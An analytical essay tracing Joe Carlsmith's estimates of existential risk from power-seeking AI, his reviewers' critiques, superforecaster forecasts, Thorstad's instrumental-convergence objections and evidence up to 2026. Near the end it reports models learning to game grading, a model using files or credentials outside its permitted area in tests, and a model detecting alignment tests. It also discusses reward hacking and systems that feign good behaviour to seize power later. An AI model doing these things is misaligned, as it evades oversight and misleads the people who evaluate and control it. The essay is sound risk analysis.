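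In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) expected people to be able to stop a dangerous system. He compared such a system to China, which he considered badly misaligned. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military, but other countries keep it in check. He argued that rival AI systems would also keep each other in check, unless they all failed in the same way and deceived people together for years. Governments could also bomb data centres or block shipments of chips. He added that people are usually too cautious about new technology. In 2020, for example, no country deliberately infected volunteers to test coronavirus vaccines, even though this could have brought the vaccines months earlier.

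Carlsmith replied that rivalry among AI systems protects people only if people can still compete. Competition among humans, for example, hasn't given chimpanzees any power. He also argued that the systems wouldn't need to conspire, because if nobody knew how to align an APS system, everyone who built one would build a misaligned one.

Aschenbrenner also gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He thought people would resist a monstrous AI but might let a subtly misaligned one take over, such as one that maximised GDP and neglected opera. He thought such an AI might even have better values than humans do. Carlsmith thought most people in these scenarios would want to stop the takeover but be unable to, and he saw no reason why an AI trained to maximise clicks on a website should develop good values. With Carlsmith's timelines, Aschenbrenner's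 estimate would have been 1.3% instead of 0.5%.

Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave a different reason for his low estimate of 2%. He suspected that nobody will manage to build APS systems without first understanding a good deal about AI goals, and he doubted that developers will instil those goals through anything as crude as training data. But his 2% comes mostly from his 10% for timelines. Replacing that 10% with Carlsmith's 65% would raise his estimate to 11%, more than twice Carlsmith's original 5%.

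Thorstad, also a philosopher, wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. He assigned probabilities of 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment, which together reduce his overall estimate by a factor of 200,000. He has since developed his criticisms at greater length.

### Whether the reviews changed his mind

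In the 2022 notes, the Harvard lecture and the 2023 essay, Carlsmith doesn't credit any reviewer with the change. The best evidence that reviewers influenced him is in his replies from 2021. When Soares argued that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of a complete takeover, Carlsmith wrote that he had been "thinking for a bit about revising" premise five, because the two outcomes might be more closely linked than he had assumed. Premise five is one of the four he later said had risen most, and doubling it to 80% would alone have raised his total to 10.3%. But "for a bit" suggests he had started to reconsider before he read Soares's comment.

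Carlsmith gave a similar reply to Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a frightening failure would lead to a worldwide moratorium. He argued that there might be only a narrow range of capability in which AI systems could cause such a scare but couldn't take over.

Garfinkel, a sceptic, may also have influenced him. In the comments under the published reviews, Garfinkel wrote that his own estimate of 0.4% was lower than he would have predicted, and that the long chain of premises might have biased it downwards. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible and said he was working out how to address it. About three months later, he raised the same worry in the lecture where he announced his new estimate. Elsewhere in the comments, he told Kokotajlo that he had raised his probability that a trillion-fold increase in computing power would be enough for advanced AI, apparently from 55% to 65%. But that change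 concerns timelines, which he didn't name among the premises that had moved most.

Soares had also argued that people should become much more confident in the later premises once they suppose that the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith's 2023 explanation describes a similar mistake: he concluded that he hadn't properly imagined living in a world with APS systems. But he had already discussed the multiple-stage fallacy in the report they reviewed, and he presents his earlier lack of fear as something he noticed on his own. The reviews plausibly helped change his mind, but nothing he has written proves it.

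## How much the change should move anyone else

Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled, but whether other people should raise theirs depends on why he raised his. If he had found new evidence, people who hadn't seen it should raise their estimates too, because his change would be a sign that the evidence supported a higher one. If he had corrected a mistake in his own reasoning, only people who had made the same mistake should raise theirs, including anyone who had adopted his 5%, which rested on that mistake. If he had drifted towards the opinions of the people around him, his change would give nobody else a reason to raise theirs.

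In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith leans towards thinking his original 5% estimate was a mistake. Yudkowsky agrees and blames Carlsmith's social circle, so he uses social pressure to explain the 5%, not the increase. Thorstad doubts that anyone can estimate the risk. If he is right, neither number should persuade anybody. Of the three, only Carlsmith considers whether new evidence justified the change, and he leaves the question open.

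### Whether Carlsmith wanted to sound moderate

In August 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He used "moderates" for people who try to persuade AI companies to take cheap safety measures, and "radicals" for people who campaign for costly restrictions. He argued that moderates have to stay well informed because they spend their time arguing with experts who notice when they are wrong.

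Yudkowsky asked in the comments how the moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd. His examples were Cotra's model, with its median date of 2050, and Carlsmith's "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate of 5%". He complained that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. He thought that moderates believe whatever sounds reasonable to the people they spend time with, and that reality is different.

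Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had misstated the premise. Carlsmith gave an 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems if they are feasible, not that anyone would try to build agentic AI of any kind. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

The commenter agreed that the report suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy and wasn't defending it, but would have put the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems at only about 90%. Yudkowsky offered to bet against even that figure, and suggested that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The commenter had a much higher bar in mind, and was also allowing for the chance that some other kind of AI, perhaps one that doesn't model how to gain power over people, will be more competitive by the time anyone can build APS systems. On reflection, they thought 95% might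 be closer.

The premise about incentives can't be a large part of why Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was as low as 5%. If his other figures stay the same, raising the probability of this premise to 90% brings the total to 5.8%, and raising it to 100% brings the total to 6.4%.

The thread then turned to hindsight. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued that Yudkowsky was saying the people he listed had been wrong in a way that looks obvious once you think about it, which suggests a fault in how they think. Another commenter called this hindsight bias. The commenter argued that if someone recorded a correct prediction in advance, others should trust that person's worldview more, but that a later claim that the answer was obvious adds nothing, because people may say so whether or not it was. Wentworth replied that hindsight can still teach people something. He gave the example of modern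 readers, who can see that some old philosophers' syllogisms prove nothing about the world, even if they would have fallen for them at the time.

The hindsight objection is particularly strong for the 5% estimate, because events haven't settled the question. Carlsmith's forecast runs to 2070, and someone at 5% would expect no catastrophe by 2025, as would many people at 50%. Fast progress since 2021 makes Cotra's dates look late, but it doesn't show how dangerous APS systems will be.

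Yudkowsky widened the charge in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's views, and that he should expect MIRI's chances of funding to depend on those views. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who thought the risk was above 10% had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind them.

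One researcher, who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that the funder's view in 2020 was roughly 30 years to advanced AI and a 10% chance of ruin. But they remembered one of its employees refusing to share an opinion, so that grantees wouldn't shape their own around it. They also thought 10% still looked reasonable, since little evidence about the risk had come in.

A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post mentioned Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Carlsmith had used. Ord had put the existential risk from AI at 10% in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Carlsmith could therefore have doubled his estimate and still agreed with a respected figure, which makes it less likely that he chose 5% to fit in. Yudkowsky would answer that 10% is also far too low.

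The date of the revision also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's account. He treats ChatGPT's release as the point when "5% risk" stopped sounding moderate, but OpenAI released it in November 2022, six months after Carlsmith added the higher estimate to his report. A sentence in an abstract is hardly the institutional backing Yudkowsky asked about, but it shows that an Open Philanthropy employee had publicly abandoned the 5% estimate while, by Yudkowsky's account, it still sounded moderate.

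Yudkowsky's August comment and December post both criticise the 5% without mentioning that Carlsmith had raised it more than three years earlier. Carlsmith also used the 5% for comparison when he published a new set of forecasts in October 2023. People may keep returning to the old number because Carlsmith published six credences for it, which they can dispute, and none for "above 10%".

### What the superforecasters thought

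Those new forecasts came from people outside Carlsmith's circle. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, to assess his premises. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed and recommended a $231,000 contract.

Carlsmith describes the design in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. At least ten forecasters, some of them AI experts, first worked alone. They answered much the same questions as the 2021 reviewers, plus one on whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different total from the one they would have guessed directly. They then discussed their forecasts as a team on a shared platform, and other superforecasters joined in. After a final round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of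 everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which cover timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their medians for these multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But if those premises are true, their remaining figures imply a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with his 25%. They expected alignment to be hard but expected people to contain the consequences. In his March 2022 lecture, Carlsmith said his probabilities for high-impact failures and disempowerment were among those that had risen most. The superforecasters were therefore far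 more optimistic than he had been in 2021 about two premises on which he had since become more pessimistic.

Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. This could be a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy, but medians from separate questions don't have to multiply to the median overall estimate. The group also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% over the longer period. Carlsmith noted that the definitions of AGI and APS systems differ, so 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems can both be right, but he wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap.

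He lowered his estimate only "somewhat" in response. The written reviews hadn't changed his mind much, superforecasters have less of a track record on questions this distant, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also thought that the catastrophe premise was largely a question of ethics, on which he had little reason to defer to forecasters. But he accepted that the lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

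An outsider with no strong view has more reason than Carlsmith to give the superforecasters weight. They worked through the same premises and published their figures for each, which he has not done for his revised estimate.

### Whether the argument supports any number

In 2021 Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, far below the superforecasters' 1%, and he later called his own estimate "too generous". In a June 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger form of instrumental convergence than anyone has defended.

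The argument for existential risk requires many AI systems to seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. This doesn't follow from the claim that power would help with many goals, or even from the claim that many AI systems would seek some of it. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

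One common argument is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, which will seek this much power. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. He accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. An agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head, and another hoarded keys instead of using them to open chests. But these systems were simple, and he expects systems that understand language to make such mistakes less often. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives.

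That exchange is weak evidence. It shows that GPT-4o can recognise a terrible plan, but Carlsmith's main worry was a system that behaves well only to gain power later, and such a system would give the same answer.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can shut itself down, or stay on and then choose between two other outcomes. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0 points, staying on is best in four of the six ways to assign those values, because it leaves more options open. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result and conjectured that capable agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

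Thorstad replies that an agent might keep its options open to save the whales. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting method implies that most agents will choose to go there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting options is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

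The number of possible goals also doesn't show which ones training will produce. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to want to harm her. Garfinkel had made a similar point with his toy car.

If Thorstad is right, Carlsmith's premises about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures lose much of their support, but they could still be true. Thorstad's objections might justify going below Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, but they don't justify the 0.1% that Thorstad gave in 2021. He would need strong reasons to expect power-seeking to be easy to prevent, and his remarks about language models only begin to provide them. The paper lists Carlsmith's premises without mentioning his 5% estimate or the later one of above 10%.

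### How sure a sceptic can be

Carlsmith uses Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, to challenge people with very low estimates. Someone whose beliefs are coherent gives at most a 1/x chance that their estimate will ever rise x-fold. A person who starts at 0.00002% can therefore give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching 1%.

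Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6, then still hypothetical, turns out to be very impressive and such a person's estimate rises to 1%. If the model's abilities caused the change, the person should have thought beforehand that a model that good had less than a one-in-50,000 chance. If they had thought it more likely than not, their estimate after seeing it should still be below 0.00004%.

He makes the same point about people who won't worry until the argument appears in a leading journal. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear in the next few years, and would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% if it did, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

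None of this brings a sceptic close to Carlsmith's revised estimate. Someone who sees a 1% chance of later being persuaded that the risk is 10% only needs to put it at 0.1% today.

Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule mechanically. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40 a few seconds later. Their estimate has risen ten-billion-fold because they never had a precise number, not because they reasoned badly or saw astonishing evidence. Carlsmith's advice to say "oops" applies equally to someone with Thorstad's estimate who later becomes alarmed and thinks 20% is right.

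Carlsmith suspects that his real disagreement with Thorstad is about whether estimating AI risk makes sense at all. Someone who refuses to give a number avoids the challenge but also can't cite 0.00002% as evidence that the risk is negligible.

### The premises in 2026

Events since 2021 give outsiders a better reason to raise their estimates than Carlsmith's note does. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they are weak evidence about persuasion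 or military strategy. But an APS system needs to outdo the best humans at only some powerful tasks, and Carlsmith's 65% for timelines now looks low.

His 80% for incentives looks low too. Even the commenter who corrected Yudkowsky in the August 2025 thread thought that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system. Raising both premises to 95% and leaving the other 2021 credences alone gives a total of 8.9%. Someone who accepted all of Carlsmith's original figures could therefore get most of the way to his revised estimate using evidence that has appeared since 2021, without deferring to him.

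People still disagree about how hard alignment is and how likely AI is to disempower humanity. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worried that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that they are learning to game the grading. That month Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security reported that in tests with deliberately weakened restrictions, the model used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

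Christiano and Anthropic could both be right, because he was forecasting what future systems will do and Anthropic was assessing one existing model. Christiano's warning rests on an argument about where current training methods lead, and Anthropic's rating draws on observed behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The better a model is at spotting tests, the weaker its good behaviour in them is as evidence that it is practically PS-aligned, which depends on what it does once deployed.
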